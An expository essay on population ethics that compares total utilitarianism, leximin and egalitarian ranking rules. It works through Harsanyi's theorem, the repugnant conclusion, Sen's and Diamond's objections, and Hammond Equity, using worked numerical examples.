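# Total utilitarianism, leximin and egalitarian rules for comparing populations

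## What it means to rank populations by welfare

Population axiology is the branch of ethics that ranks populations from better to worse when they may differ in how well people live, who those people are and how many there are. Ordinary decisions often raise this question. In *Population axiology*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves gives the examples of having another child, paying for condoms in the developing world, and keeping climate change from lowering the number of people the Earth can support. Each of these choices affects whether some people will ever live. Economists came to the same problem through public policy, because cost-benefit analysts often have to judge projects that change population size. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1997), in *Price-Independent Welfare Prescriptions and Population Size*, point out that these include public-health and infrastructure projects.

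### Populations as lists of numbers

The usual way to compare populations is to represent each as a list of numbers, one for each person who ever lives, including past and future people. Each number is a person's *welfare level*, which stands for how good that person's whole life is for them. For example, (2, 8) is a population of two, one badly off and the other doing well, and (4, 4, 4) is a population of three. A rule for ranking populations takes any two such lists and either ranks one above the other or ranks them equally.

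The lists leave out much that people may care about, such as whether the well-off deserve what they have or whether a culture survives. Greaves does not deny that such things matter. They are assumed to be the same in both populations, so that the comparison depends only on welfare.

Total utilitarianism ranks populations by the sum of their welfare levels. Leximin compares the worst-off person in each population, then the second worst off if those two tie, and so on. Egalitarian rules let inequality lower a population's value without giving the worst off absolute priority. For example, one population of two people might have welfare levels (2, 8) and another (4, 5). The sums are 10 and 9, so total utilitarianism ranks the first higher. Leximin ranks the second higher because 4 is more than 2, and would do so even if the 8 were 8,000. An egalitarian rule could rank either one higher, depending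 on how much weight it gives to the gap between 2 and 8.

Economists also use the word "egalitarian" for *maximin*, the rule that ranks populations only by the welfare of their worst-off member. The word better suits rules that count inequality itself as a loss, which maximin does not do. It treats (1, 1) and (1, 9) as equally good, despite the inequality in the second. In *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, the economists Blackorby and Bossert (2004) class maximin among the "positional dictatorships", rules under which the ranking depends only on the welfare of whoever holds a single rank in society.

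### Choices with fixed and with changing numbers

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) set up much of the modern debate. In it, he sorted choices by asking whether exactly the same people would ever live whichever option one takes and, if not, whether the same number of people would.

A change in income tax moves money between people who exist either way, so the two lists to compare have the same length. A child allowance that persuades some couples to have a third child makes one list longer than the other. A climate policy can do the same on a far larger scale.

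The tax also changes who meets whom and when they have children. Parfit holds that anyone whose parents had not conceived them within a month of the actual date would in fact never have existed, so very many policies affect who is born. But these effects are usually unpredictable, and when they are, he thinks we may ignore them and treat the choice as if the same people would exist whichever option we chose.

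A rule for ranking populations of the same size does not determine how to rank populations of different sizes. Total and average welfare give the same ranking of tax reforms that leave the number of people unchanged, but they can rank populations differently when the number changes. Adding a person with welfare 3 to the population (6, 6) raises the total from 12 to 15 and lowers the average from 6 to 5.

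### What a ranking has to satisfy

Total utilitarianism and leximin are both *complete* and *transitive*. Completeness means that they compare every pair of populations. Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Completeness is more contested, and some philosophers give it up in response to difficult puzzles about population.

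*Anonymity* requires that it make no difference who has which level. If Ann and Bob trade places, the population is exactly as good as before. The *Pareto condition* requires that a population be better if at least one person is better off in it and nobody is worse off. (A weaker form applies only when everybody gains. Maximin passes the weaker form and fails the stronger one, since it sees no improvement in going from (1, 5) to (1, 9). Leximin's tie-break repairs this.)

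Pareto and anonymity together can rank populations that Pareto alone cannot. Suppose Ann and Bob have welfare levels of 3 and 7 under one policy, and 8 and 4 under another. Bob is worse off under the second, so Pareto does not rank the two policies. But by anonymity (8, 4) is as good as (4, 8), and (4, 8) is better than (3, 7) for both of them. Given transitivity, the second policy must be better. The same reasoning applies even if the two populations contain entirely different people, as long as they are the same size. It fails when the sizes differ, because someone is always left without a counterpart.

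### What the numbers have to mean

Numbers represent welfare levels much as they represent weights in kilograms. The levels are not themselves numbers, and other numbers could represent them equally well. Jacob Nebel's account in *Ethics without numbers* (2023) starts from this point. Which facts about welfare the numbers need to represent depends on the rule used to rank populations.

Suppose that nobody can compare one person's welfare with another's, so Ann's and Bob's welfare scales have separate, arbitrary units. By anonymity, (1, 2) and (2, 1) are equally good, where Ann's welfare is listed first. We can now change the scales so that 1 stays 1 and 2 becomes 10 on Ann's, while 1 becomes 5 and 2 becomes 6 on Bob's. This changes nobody's welfare, so the two populations, now written (1, 6) and (10, 5), should still be equally good. But by anonymity (10, 5) is as good as (5, 10), in which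 both people are better off than in (1, 6), so even the weak Pareto condition rules out the tie. This is a simple result related to the impossibility theorem that Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Blackorby and Bossert conclude from results of this kind that any reasonable rule must compare welfare between people.

Leximin requires only comparisons of welfare levels, at least when population size is fixed. If we know only who is better off than whom, any relabelling that keeps the order is as accurate as the original. In the choice between (2, 8) and (4, 5), for example, we could replace the 8 with a 6. Leximin ranks (4, 5) higher either way, but the total utilitarian ranking reverses, because the first population's total falls from 10 to 8 while the second's remains 9.

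Ranking populations by total welfare requires comparing one person's gains with another's losses. In the move from (4, 5) to (2, 8), one person loses 2 and the other gains 3, so total utilitarianism favors the move because the gain is larger than the loss. A welfare scale that allows such comparisons is like the Celsius scale, on which differences are meaningful but the zero point is a convention. When the populations being compared are the same size, the choice of zero doesn't affect their ranking, since adding 10 to every person's level raises both totals equally.

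Subtracting the same amount from everyone's welfare level can change how total utilitarianism ranks populations of different sizes. The lists (5, 5) and (4, 4, 4) have totals of 10 and 12, so the larger population ranks higher. If welfare is measured on a scale with an arbitrary zero, like Celsius, we can lower every level by 3. The lists become (2, 2) and (1, 1, 1), with totals of 4 and 3, and the smaller population now ranks higher. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) found in *Information Invariance in Variable-Population Social-Choice Problems* that avoiding impossibility results requires assuming more information about welfare when the population varies than when it is fixed. Leximin has a version of the same problem. The list (5, 5) has no one to compare with the third person in (4, 4, 4), so the rule needs a further assumption about that person.

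### The neutral level

Total utilitarians set zero on the welfare scale at the *neutral level*, above which a life is worth living and below which it is not. By Blackorby and colleagues' test, a rational, fully informed, self-interested person would prefer not to have the experiences of a life below neutrality. They also give an example of setting zero elsewhere, which in effect describes a planner who ranks populations by total income. This planner would count adding anyone with any income as an improvement, even someone too poor to have a life worth living.

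Where the neutral level lies is a harder question. Nebel (2023), in *The Sum of Well-Being*, collects five proposals for the zero:

- a life whose existence makes the world neither better nor worse
- a life that never gets better or worse as it goes on
- the value that lives approach as they become arbitrarily short
- the value of never existing
- the worst possible life in the outcomes under comparison

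These may not all pick out the same level. The first has another drawback, because it settles by definition when an extra person improves a population, which is one of the points on which the rules differ.

Nebel also has a more basic worry, that calling a level of welfare zero does not make it an absence of welfare. Water at 0 °C still has a temperature, and two systems at 2 °C do not have a combined temperature of 4 °C. Unless there is a reason to think that a neutral life contains no welfare, the "sum of welfare" is a sum of distances from a chosen level. Nebel leaves open whether there is such a reason. A total utilitarian could probably accept the weaker reading, because a sum of distances from the neutral level still ranks populations. But the choice of that level would then be a moral claim that needs a defence.

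### The repugnant conclusion

Parfit's *repugnant conclusion* has dominated the subject since 1984. Take any population of ten billion or more people who all live extremely well. According to the repugnant conclusion, some far bigger population would be better, if nothing else differed, although the lives in it are only "barely worth living". Adding up welfare implies this conclusion. For example, ten billion people at level 100 have a total of one trillion, and two trillion people at level 1 have twice that.

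Parfit's case became the standard test partly because it takes to an extreme a trade that nearly everyone accepts, a lower average quality of life in exchange for more people. The online introduction *Population Ethics* gives a mild version, in which almost anyone would rank our world of about eight billion people above a world with a single, slightly happier inhabitant. In Parfit's case, the trade gives up nearly everything that made the original lives good.

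Arrhenius and Andersson (2022), in *The Repugnant Conclusion*, report that it is surprisingly difficult to find a theory that avoids the repugnant conclusion without other very counterintuitive results, and they do not regard it as a problem only for total utilitarians. According to Greaves, the field's impossibility theorems, which prove that no ranking can satisfy certain lists of attractive conditions, all include avoiding the repugnant conclusion or some close relative of it as a condition. People who accept the conclusion and its relatives therefore avoid all of these theorems.

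The test has since lost some of its authority. In 2021 twenty-nine philosophers and economists, including Zuber and Venkatesh, declared in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* that a theory can imply the conclusion and still be minimally adequate, though they disagreed about why. One argument is that people have no intuitive grasp of such enormous numbers and may picture lives barely worth living as bad lives. Another is that "a life worth living" may have no clear meaning until one has chosen a way to rank populations, which would also be a problem for the neutral level. The signatories took no position on whether avoiding the conclusion is desirable, so implying it may still count as evidence against a theory without being enough to reject it.

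### Better outcomes and right action

Suppose a couple's third child would have a good life and nobody else's life would go better or worse. Total utilitarianism ranks the world with the child above the world without, but it does not follow that the couple must have the child. The ranking may give them a moral reason to do so, but as Greaves notes, other reasons can easily override it, and the view that people must always bring about the best available outcome may be false. Someone who rejects that view can hold that coercing people into parenthood is wrong even if a better population would result, or that people may give extra weight to their own plans.

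The puzzles also arise for theories that do not judge acts purely by their outcomes. Greaves argues that any plausible moral theory gives some weight to how well things turn out, and so needs a ranking of outcomes. Philippa Foot and John Taurek are among the few who disagree. Dropping the ranking would help little, because Gustaf Arrhenius has proved analogues of the impossibility theorems that replace "is better than" with "ought to choose rather than", and they produce essentially the same conflicts.

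## The case for total utilitarianism

Total utilitarianism gives a population the value

w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

where w₁ to wₙ are the welfare levels of its n members, measured from the neutral level. The usual case for it starts from impartial concern. If it is good for Ann's life to go one unit better, it is just as good for Bob's life to go one unit better, since nothing about being Ann makes her welfare matter more. Utilitarians add that two such gains are twice as good as one, no matter who gets them or how well off those people already are.

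That addition needs an argument. Leximin also treats Ann and Bob alike, because it satisfies anonymity, yet it gives far more weight to a unit for someone at level 2 than to a unit for someone at level 80. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, finds that Jeremy Bentham told his readers to sum but never said why. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick and Richard Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took the summing for granted.

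One popular argument uses a "veil of ignorance", behind which you know how every life goes under each policy but not which life is yours. According to the *Introduction* to an online textbook on utilitarianism, someone equally likely to be anyone would prudently choose the policy with the most welfare overall. If one policy gives two people welfare levels of 2 and 8, and another gives them 4 and 5, your expected welfare is 5 under the first and 4.5 under the second, so you choose the first.

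But someone who dislikes risk might well choose (4, 5), where the worst possible result is 4, so the strength of the veil argument depends on the theory of risk it assumes. The economist John Harsanyi used this device in 1953 and concluded in favor of utilitarianism. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar one in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), but he barred the people behind the veil from using probabilities and had them look to the worst position instead. Critics mentioned in *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) question how anyone could know that all rational people would agree on either principle.

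### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave a second argument, which needs no veil. It concerns *prospects*, which are options that give various outcomes various probabilities. In the version that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk present, it has three premises:

- What is good for each person obeys expected utility theory. One can assign numbers called *utilities* to outcomes so that one prospect is better for Ann than another exactly when its probability-weighted average utility is higher.
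- What is good overall obeys expected utility theory as well.
- *Ex-ante Pareto* holds. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

Expected utility theory rests on four axioms. Two are completeness and transitivity, now applied to prospects. *Independence* means that if one prospect is better than another, mixing the same chance of a third prospect into both does not change which is better. *Continuity* means, loosely, that no outcome is infinitely better than another.

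An outcome's utility for a person is set by the gamble that is equally good for them. In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's illustration, Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so a banana has utility 1 for each of them and a coconut 0. Suppose an apple is as good for Ann as a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut, so that it has utility 0.6 for her, and a strawberry likewise has utility 0.8 for Bob. On the scale of overall goodness, a banana for each of them is 1 and a coconut for each is 0. The problem is to find where an apple for Ann and a strawberry for Bob falls on that scale.

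The proof compares two coin tosses.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matched toss | Ann gets an apple, Bob a strawberry | Both get coconuts |
| Opposed toss | Ann gets an apple, Bob a coconut | Ann gets a coconut, Bob a strawberry |

In either toss, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Neither has any reason to prefer one toss to the other, so by ex-ante Pareto the tosses are equally good overall. The value of a toss is the average of the values of its two results, and coconuts for both is worth 0. So the value of an apple for Ann and a strawberry for Bob equals the value of an apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob, plus the value of a coconut for Ann and a strawberry for Bob, which is why total utilitarianism adds value across people.

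When Bob gets a coconut either way, Ann's apple is as good for her as a 60% chance of a banana, so it is worth 0.6 times the value of a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob. If that value is 0.5, Ann's apple adds 0.3. If a banana for Bob alone is also worth 0.5, his strawberry adds 0.4, for a total of 0.7. Overall value is a weighted sum of utilities, in which each person's weight is the value of moving that person alone from the bottom of their scale to the top. The same reasoning works for any number of people, provided that one person's outcome can vary freely while another's stays fixed. Harsanyi relied on this assumption from the start but made it explicit only in 1992.

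The three premises so far allow unequal weights, such as 0.9 for Ann and 0.1 for Bob. Anonymity rules out unequal weights if welfare levels are comparable between people, because swapping Ann's and Bob's levels must leave the value unchanged. The formula then becomes u(w₁) + … + u(wₙ), where the same function u converts each person's welfare into utility.

The result is fairly robust. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that small violations of Pareto lead only to small departures from a weighted sum. But egalitarians propose a larger violation. The opposed toss always gives one person a fruit they like and the other a coconut, while the matched toss gives them similar fortunes however the coin lands. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself can prefer the matched toss even though neither Ann nor Bob does. Several critics, including Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve,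 therefore accept Pareto when outcomes are certain but reject it for prospects.

### When the number of people changes

Harsanyi's theorem assumes a fixed set of people. If a third child would exist in one outcome but not in another, applying ex-ante Pareto requires knowing whether existing is better for the child than never existing, and many philosophers deny that this comparison makes sense. The theorem also doesn't determine where zero lies on the utility scale or whether to take the total or the average, and both matter once the number of people can change. Harsanyi himself wrote of "the arithmetical mean of the utilities of all individuals" (quoted in the post *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism*), which is average utilitarianism if applied to populations of any size.

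In *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017) rebuilt the argument to cover populations of different sizes. They again start with a fixed population and use three premises. *Anteriority* means that only the prospect each person faces matters, not how different people's outcomes are correlated. *Reduction to Prospects* is the premise that when everyone faces the same prospect and is certain to end up at the same level as everyone else, whatever is better for each person is better overall. *Two-Stage Anonymity* means that swapping people's places makes no difference, even if they swap in only some of a lottery's possible outcomes.

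McCarthy and colleagues derive the veil of ignorance from these premises, whereas Harsanyi's earlier argument had assumed it. Under the veil, the better of two options is the one that would be better for a person with an equal chance of occupying each place in it. The proof does not use expected utility theory.

To compare populations of different sizes, they add non-existence, written Ω, to the list of things that can happen to a person. With a pool of three possible people, the population (6, 6) corresponds to a two-thirds chance of level 6 and a one-third chance of not existing, while (5, 5, 5) corresponds to level 5 for sure. The pool could also have had four members, or four hundred, with the extra ones existing in neither population, and the ranking should not depend on the pool's size. A further premise, *Omega Independence*, ensures that it doesn't. Under this premise, mixing the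 same chance of non-existence into two prospects never changes which is better.

The choice of rule then depends on how we value a chance of non-existence, which Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, calls "the risky existential question". If we rank prospects by expected welfare, each of three answers to this question leads to a different rule.

| How non-existence counts | Value of (6, 6) | Value of (5, 5, 5) | Resulting rule |
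|---|---|---|---|
| Like a life at the neutral level, 0 | 4 | 5 | Total utilitarianism |
| Like a life at some higher level, here 4 | 5⅓ | 5 | Critical-level utilitarianism |
| Not at all: only welfare if one exists matters | 6 | 5 | Average utilitarianism |

One could also hold that non-existence is incomparable with any life. Thomas and his co-authors develop one version of this view, in which no two options with different expected population sizes are comparable. This leaves too many options unranked for a theory meant to guide population policy.

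McCarthy and colleagues try to avoid basing the theorem on the claim that existing can be better for someone than never existing. The ranking of single-person prospects can be read as a ranking of worlds with at most one person, so that "a life of torment is worse than Ω" means only that a world containing one tormented person is worse than an empty world. People who deny that the victim would have been better off never existing can still accept that. But the value of an extra person is then an assumption about one-person worlds, and someone who thinks that adding happy people is neutral will make a different assumption and get a different rule. *Utilitarianism is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* reaches an additive rule for changing populations by another route. Its premise about what is better for individuals applies only to people who are certain to exist, so the argument doesn't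 require comparing life with non-existence.

McCarthy and colleagues' theorem is also compatible with more views than its title suggests. If one person's prospects are ranked first by how well they avoid the worst welfare levels, the same premises yield leximin. So a total utilitarian who relies on this result must still defend two claims: that one person's prospects should be ranked by expected welfare, and that non-existence counts as a neutral life.

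### Critical-level and average utilitarianism

*Critical-level utilitarianism* gives a population the value

(w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (wₙ − c)

where c is the critical level. Adding a person at exactly c changes nothing, adding someone above it is an improvement, and adding someone below it makes things worse. With c at zero the rule is total utilitarianism. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1997), in *Rationalizable Solutions to Pure Population Problems*, recommend a critical level above neutrality in order to avoid the repugnant conclusion, since lives barely worth living then subtract from the sum however many there are. The obvious discomfort is that a life can be worth living for the person who has it and still make the population worse.

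*Average utilitarianism* gives a population the value

(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n

and its motive is the thought that a good population is one in which people live well, not one with many people in it. A person behind the veil who took their own existence for granted would choose the population with the highest average.

Blackorby and colleagues compare the rules using a problem in which a planner divides a fixed stock of a resource equally and chooses how many people will exist. Suppose the stock is 1,600 units and a person with x units has welfare √x − 1. Under total utilitarianism, the best population is 400 people with 4 units each, at welfare 1. Under critical-level utilitarianism with a critical level of 1, it is 100 people with 16 units each, at welfare 3. Under average utilitarianism, it is a single person with all 1,600 units, at welfare 39. A higher critical level always means a smaller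 best population, and under average utilitarianism the best population is one person however large the stock is.

Average utilitarians also have to decide what to average when the future is uncertain. Suppose Cat will exist at level 2, and Ann and Bob each have an even chance of existing at level 8. If one coin toss decides whether both of them exist or neither does, the population is (8, 8, 2) or (2), with averages of 6 and 2, so the expected average is 4. If the toss instead decides which one of them exists, the average is 5 either way. Each person's prospect is the same in both cases, so ranking options by expected average violates Anteriority. The version that McCarthy and colleagues derive divides expected total welfare by the expected number of people, which gives 5 in both cases.

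### Sen's objection

The economist Amartya Sen argued that Harsanyi had not defended utilitarianism. The theorem yields a sum of utilities, which are numbers that represent preferences between gambles, whereas total utilitarians add up welfare. The two sums rank every pair of populations of the same size alike if the function u from welfare w to utility is a straight line, such as 2w + 3, but they rank some pairs differently if u is curved. If u is √w, two people at level 5 have a total utility of about 4.5, while one at 10 and one at 0 have about 3.2, although total welfare is 10 in both cases. A rule that adds up a function like √w is *prioritarian*, meaning that it counts gains for more the lower a person's level. Such a rule fits Harsanyi's premises just as well as total utilitarianism does.

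In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's reading, Harsanyi proved a link between the right attitude to inequality and the right attitude to risk. If a sure 50 is better for Ann than an even chance of 100 or 0, then u is not linear, and (50, 50) is better than (100, 0). Deriving total utilitarianism also requires *Bernoulli's hypothesis*, that one prospect is at least as good for a person as another exactly when its expected welfare is at least as high. But this hypothesis implies that a 51% chance of 100, with 0 otherwise, is better for Ann than a sure 50, and few people would risk a decent life on that gamble.

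Gustafsson and Kowalczyk grant that the hypothesis looks implausible but offer indirect support for it. Anonymity requires the same attitude to risk to be correct for everybody, and they argue that neutrality stands out because it is symmetrical. This support seems weak because, although symmetry makes neutrality a neat candidate, it gives Ann no reason to take the gamble.

Greaves replies more radically that Sen's contrast between utility and welfare has no clear content. People could always say which of two lives was better for someone, but before decision theory nothing fixed what it meant for one life to be better by twice as much. She compares lives to boxes that we can sort only by whether they fit through a door, where "twice the size" could mean twice the height or twice the volume. Gambles are one way to fix what "twice as much" means for welfare, and she argues that once Harsanyi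 had fixed it, he had defended utilitarianism as far as anyone could coherently ask. Sen thought that introspection gives us welfare differences directly. Harsanyi could not see the point of a second scale and called it a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation".

However, one of the rival ways to measure welfare, which goes back to work by Alt in 1936, uses no gambles. It ranks exchanges by whether going from life A to life B is a bigger gain than going from life C to life D. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) proves that this scale and the gambling scale coincide in a setting where Harsanyi's theorem and a parallel theorem for Alt's scale both hold. The result helps Harsanyi less than it would if it didn't depend on one of his axioms, which is far stronger than people had supposed and which a follower of Sen can reject.

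Greaves's defence also has a drawback. It supports adding up wellbeing, but still leaves open how much priority the worst off should get in health, income or happiness. Suppose Ann would give up a sure, middling life only for at least a 60% chance of the best one. The gambling scale then puts that middling life at 60, even if introspection suggests a different number. Two such lives total 120, which is more than the total for one life at 100 and one at 0, so the sum favors the equal outcome.

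### Diamond's objection

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, attacked the premise that overall goodness obeys expected utility theory. In a common version of his counterexample, two patients, Ann and Bob, have equal claims to one kidney. By anonymity, giving it to Ann is exactly as good as giving it to Bob. By independence, a coin toss between two equally good outcomes is exactly as good as either outcome. Yet it seems better to toss the coin than to give Ann the kidney outright, because the toss gives Bob a fair chance.

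Harsanyi refused to relax the axiom for public decisions. In the title of his 1975 reply, he asked whether welfare economists have "a special exemption from Bayesian rationality". A more accommodating answer is to count the unfairness as part of what happens to Bob. Losing a fair toss is then a different outcome for him from never having had a chance, and the axiom can be kept. This works well if unfair treatment makes Bob's life go worse, but less well if he never finds out. If unfairness is bad without being bad for anybody, a list of welfare levels leaves it out.

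Giving up expected utility theory does not avoid the problem. If Ann is certain to get the kidney, and we swap her with Bob in half of the possible outcomes, Two-Stage Anonymity implies that the new lottery is exactly as good as the old one. Anyone who agrees with Diamond must therefore also reject Two-Stage Anonymity, which is a premise of McCarthy and colleagues' theorem.

### The separateness of persons

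Rawls's best-known complaint is that utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons. It can be sensible to have a painful operation now for healthy years later, because the patient who suffers also benefits. Total utilitarians apply the same reasoning to society. If Bob's welfare falls from 50 to 10 so that fifty other people can gain 1 each, total welfare rises by 10, but Bob gets nothing for his loss.

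The post *utilitarianism with and without expected utility* objects that critics, including Rawls, too often target old-fashioned forms of the view. Harsanyi's theorem starts from what is good for each individual and never lets overall goodness go against their unanimous interests, so it does not treat society as one big person. This reply is fair but partial. In Harsanyi's coin tosses, each person's chance of doing well makes up for their chance of doing badly, but Bob had no chance of being one of the fifty except behind an imaginary veil.

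A utilitarian can also reply that the fifty are separate people too, and that each gain matters to the person who receives it. If lowering Bob a little would be worth it for one person to gain 1, why should the fiftieth person's gain count for nothing?

The philosophers John Taurek and T. M. Scanlon object at exactly this point. In their view a moral justification may compare one person's claim with another's, but may not pile up the claims of many and weigh the pile against one. Johan Gustafsson has answered that utilitarians don't need the pile. Suppose we can save Ann, giving levels (4, 0, 0) for Ann, Bob and Cat, or save the other two at slightly lower levels, giving (0, 3, 3). He argues as follows:

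1. (2, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 2) are equally good, because Ann and Bob have merely traded places.
2. Moving from (2, 2, 0) to (4, 0, 0) raises Ann by 2, lowers Bob by 2 and leaves Cat alone. Moving from (0, 2, 2) to (2, 0, 2) does the same. Since everyone has the same stakes in both moves, and the second move is neutral, the first is neutral too. So (4, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 0) are equally good.
3. (2, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 2) are equally good, because Ann and Cat have traded places.
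4. (0, 3, 3) is better than (0, 2, 2), because Bob and Cat gain and Ann loses nothing.
5. By transitivity, (0, 3, 3) is better than (4, 0, 0).

No step involves weighing a group against an individual. Gustafsson proves that the principles behind these steps yield the whole total utilitarian ranking for any fixed population of two or more people. A critic might object that we still end up ranking *as if* we had added. Gustafsson replies that one can reconstruct any ranking as some convoluted form of adding, so the objection would rule out every view.

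This fully answers the complaint about piles. It is much less persuasive to someone who cares about how badly off people are, because under the principle in step 2 only gains and losses matter, whatever level people start from. Gustafsson acknowledges that egalitarians will dispute this principle. Leximin ranks (2, 2, 0) above (4, 0, 0), because the second worst off person has 2 in the former and 0 in the latter, but it ranks (2, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 2) as equally good. The same gains and losses are at stake in both pairs, but in the first pair Bob's loss leaves two people at the bottom instead of one.

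## The case for leximin

Leximin compares two populations of the same size by listing each one's welfare levels from lowest to highest. The population with the higher level at the first position where the lists differ is better. If the lists are identical, the populations are equally good.

Suppose Ann, Bob and Cat have welfare levels (3, 9, 5) under one policy and (40, 3, 4) under another. Sorted from lowest to highest, these are (3, 5, 9) and (3, 4, 40). The lowest levels tie, so leximin compares the second-lowest levels and ranks the first policy higher because 5 is more than 4, regardless of Ann's 40 under the second.

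Maximin ranks these two policies equally because it compares only the lowest levels. For the same reason, it violates the Pareto condition, which leximin always satisfies. If somebody gains and nobody loses, then after sorting, no rank has a lower level than before and at least one has a higher level, even if people change places. For example, raising the middle person in (1, 5, 9) to 12 gives (1, 9, 12).

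A drawback of the tie-break is that tiny changes in welfare can reverse the ranking. Leximin ranks (1.001, 2) and even (1.000001, 2) above (1, 100), but it ranks (1, 2) below (1, 100). Maximin and total utilitarianism are *continuous*, meaning that an arbitrarily small change in welfare never reverses a strict ranking. Leximin is not continuous, and no formula can give every population a value that matches its leximin ranking. A formula could do this if welfare came only in whole-number steps. For up to nine people, adding up −1/10ʷ over everyone's welfare level w gives the leximin ranking, because each step down makes a person count ten times as much.

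### From Rawls to Sen

Economists often call leximin Rawlsian, but Rawls was answering a different question. His *difference principle* allows social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged group. *Two Interpretations of the Difference Principle* includes in its summary the further condition that the inequalities attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity. The principle applies to a society's main institutions, such as its tax system and property law. It measures advantage by *primary goods*, such as income and wealth, which Rawls presumed any rational person would want. In *Rawls's difference principle and maximin rule of allocation*, Mongin and Pivato therefore restate the principle as a maximin ranking of resource allocations.

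Sen defined and named leximin. He applied Rawls's idea to individual welfare levels and broke ties by comparing the next worst off, and so on up the ranks. He later derived the rule from axioms in *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics*. Rawls also described a "lexical" version of his principle that moves on to the second-worst-off group, but he doubted that it would matter in practice, because he thought there is nearly always some way to share the gain when the better off stand to gain a lot. In 1974 he reaffirmed maximin as his criterion.

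*On the Univocity of Rawls's Difference Principle* argues that neither maximin nor leximin captures what Rawls meant, because his principle allows inequality to rise only if the worst off become strictly better off. Leximin ranks (5, 9) above (5, 5), and maximin ranks them equally. On this reading, the difference principle forbids moving from (5, 5) to (5, 9).

Replacing resources with welfare changes who counts as worst off. Suppose Ann and Bob have the same modest resources, but Ann is content while Bob is miserable without fine wine. Bob has less welfare, so leximin gives him priority. Rawls thought this was the wrong result because he held people responsible for their own tastes. But a disabled person may need more money than others to do the same things, and an equal share of primary goods does not account for that. Sen raised this objection against Rawls (d'Aspremont and Gevers 2002,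 *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*), though he proposed comparing what people are able to do and be, not their welfare. Either way, an argument for the difference principle does not by itself justify leximin.

### Hammond Equity

The economist Peter Hammond supplied the central premise of that defence in 1976. Suppose two options affect only two people, whose interests conflict, and one of them is worse off than the other whichever option we take. *Hammond Equity* requires that the option favoring the worse-off person be at least as good. In symbols, x is at least as good as y whenever

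yᵢ < xᵢ < xⱼ < yⱼ

and everyone other than i and j has the same level in both.

The older Pigou–Dalton principle supports transfers from a better-off person to a worse-off one when the gain equals the loss and the two people do not swap ranks. Hammond Equity drops the requirement that the gain equal the loss, so it supports lowering Bob from 90 to 4 to raise Ann from 2 to 2.5.

Together with anonymity and the Pareto condition, Hammond Equity yields leximin. No further premise about measuring welfare is necessary. The surprising part is how a condition about two people comes to govern conflicts between one person and many. Take (3, 5, 5) and (2, 90, 90), where Ann's level comes first:

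1. (2.5, 4, 90) is at least as good as (2, 90, 90), by Hammond Equity applied to Ann and Bob.
2. (2.8, 4, 4) is at least as good as (2.5, 4, 90), by Hammond Equity applied to Ann and Cat.
3. (3, 5, 5) is better than (2.8, 4, 4), by Pareto.
4. By transitivity, (3, 5, 5) is better than (2, 90, 90).

If a million people were in Bob's position, we could divide Ann's gain into a million parts and weigh one part against each person's loss. Anonymity extends the argument to cases where different people are worst off under the two options. If the lowest levels are equal, the same steps apply to the lowest rank at which the options differ.

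Hammond (1979), in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, generalized the point. Under his conditions, if all choices that affect only two people are equitable in a certain sense, then all choices are equitable in that sense. Leximin's sense of equity is one of those he covers. Total utilitarianism can also be derived from a premise about two people. If moving one unit of welfare from anyone to anyone else makes no difference, then, given Pareto, the rule must rank by the sum of welfare.

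An obvious way to weaken Hammond Equity is to give priority only to people who are badly off by some absolute or relative standard. Bertil Tungodden tried this in 1999, and d'Aspremont and Gevers include his result in their survey. Suppose the worst-off person with something at stake gets priority only if their level is below some fraction, say a tenth, of the average in one of the two populations. Neither (6, 7) nor (5, 8) contains anyone that deprived. But (5, 1000) does, since its average is about 500, so (6, 7) is at least as good as (5, 1000). By Pareto, (5, 1000) is better than (5, 8), and therefore (6, 7) is better than (5, 8). The restricted premise still leads to leximin. Tungodden's result fails if the standard is the median, because making the richest person richer doesn't change the median. So there is room for limited priority, but less than one would expect.

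### Comparing levels and comparing gains

Another argument starts from what we can know about other people's welfare. In *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) found conditions for total utilitarianism and for leximin that differ only in which comparisons between people each rule may use.

| Condition | What it does | Total utilitarianism | Leximin |
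|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Makes the ranking of two options depend only on welfare in those two | Yes | Yes |
| Pareto | Counts a gain for some at no cost to others as an improvement | Yes | Yes |
| Anonymity | Ignores who has which level | Yes | Yes |
| Separability | Ignores the levels of people whom the choice does not affect | Yes | Yes |
| Minimal equity | Excludes *leximax*, which gives absolute priority to the best off | Yes | Yes |
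| Only gains comparable | Forbids using who is worse off than whom | Yes | No |
| Only levels comparable | Forbids using how large one person's gain is next to another's | No | Yes |

If only gains are comparable between people, each person's zero is arbitrary, so we can subtract a constant from one person's level in every option without changing the ranking. For example, (2, 8) and (4, 6) have the same total. Subtracting 2 from the first person's level in both options and 6 from the second person's gives (0, 2) and (2, 0), which are equally good by anonymity. The same method shows that any two options with equal totals are equally good, and it then follows from Pareto that a higher total is better.

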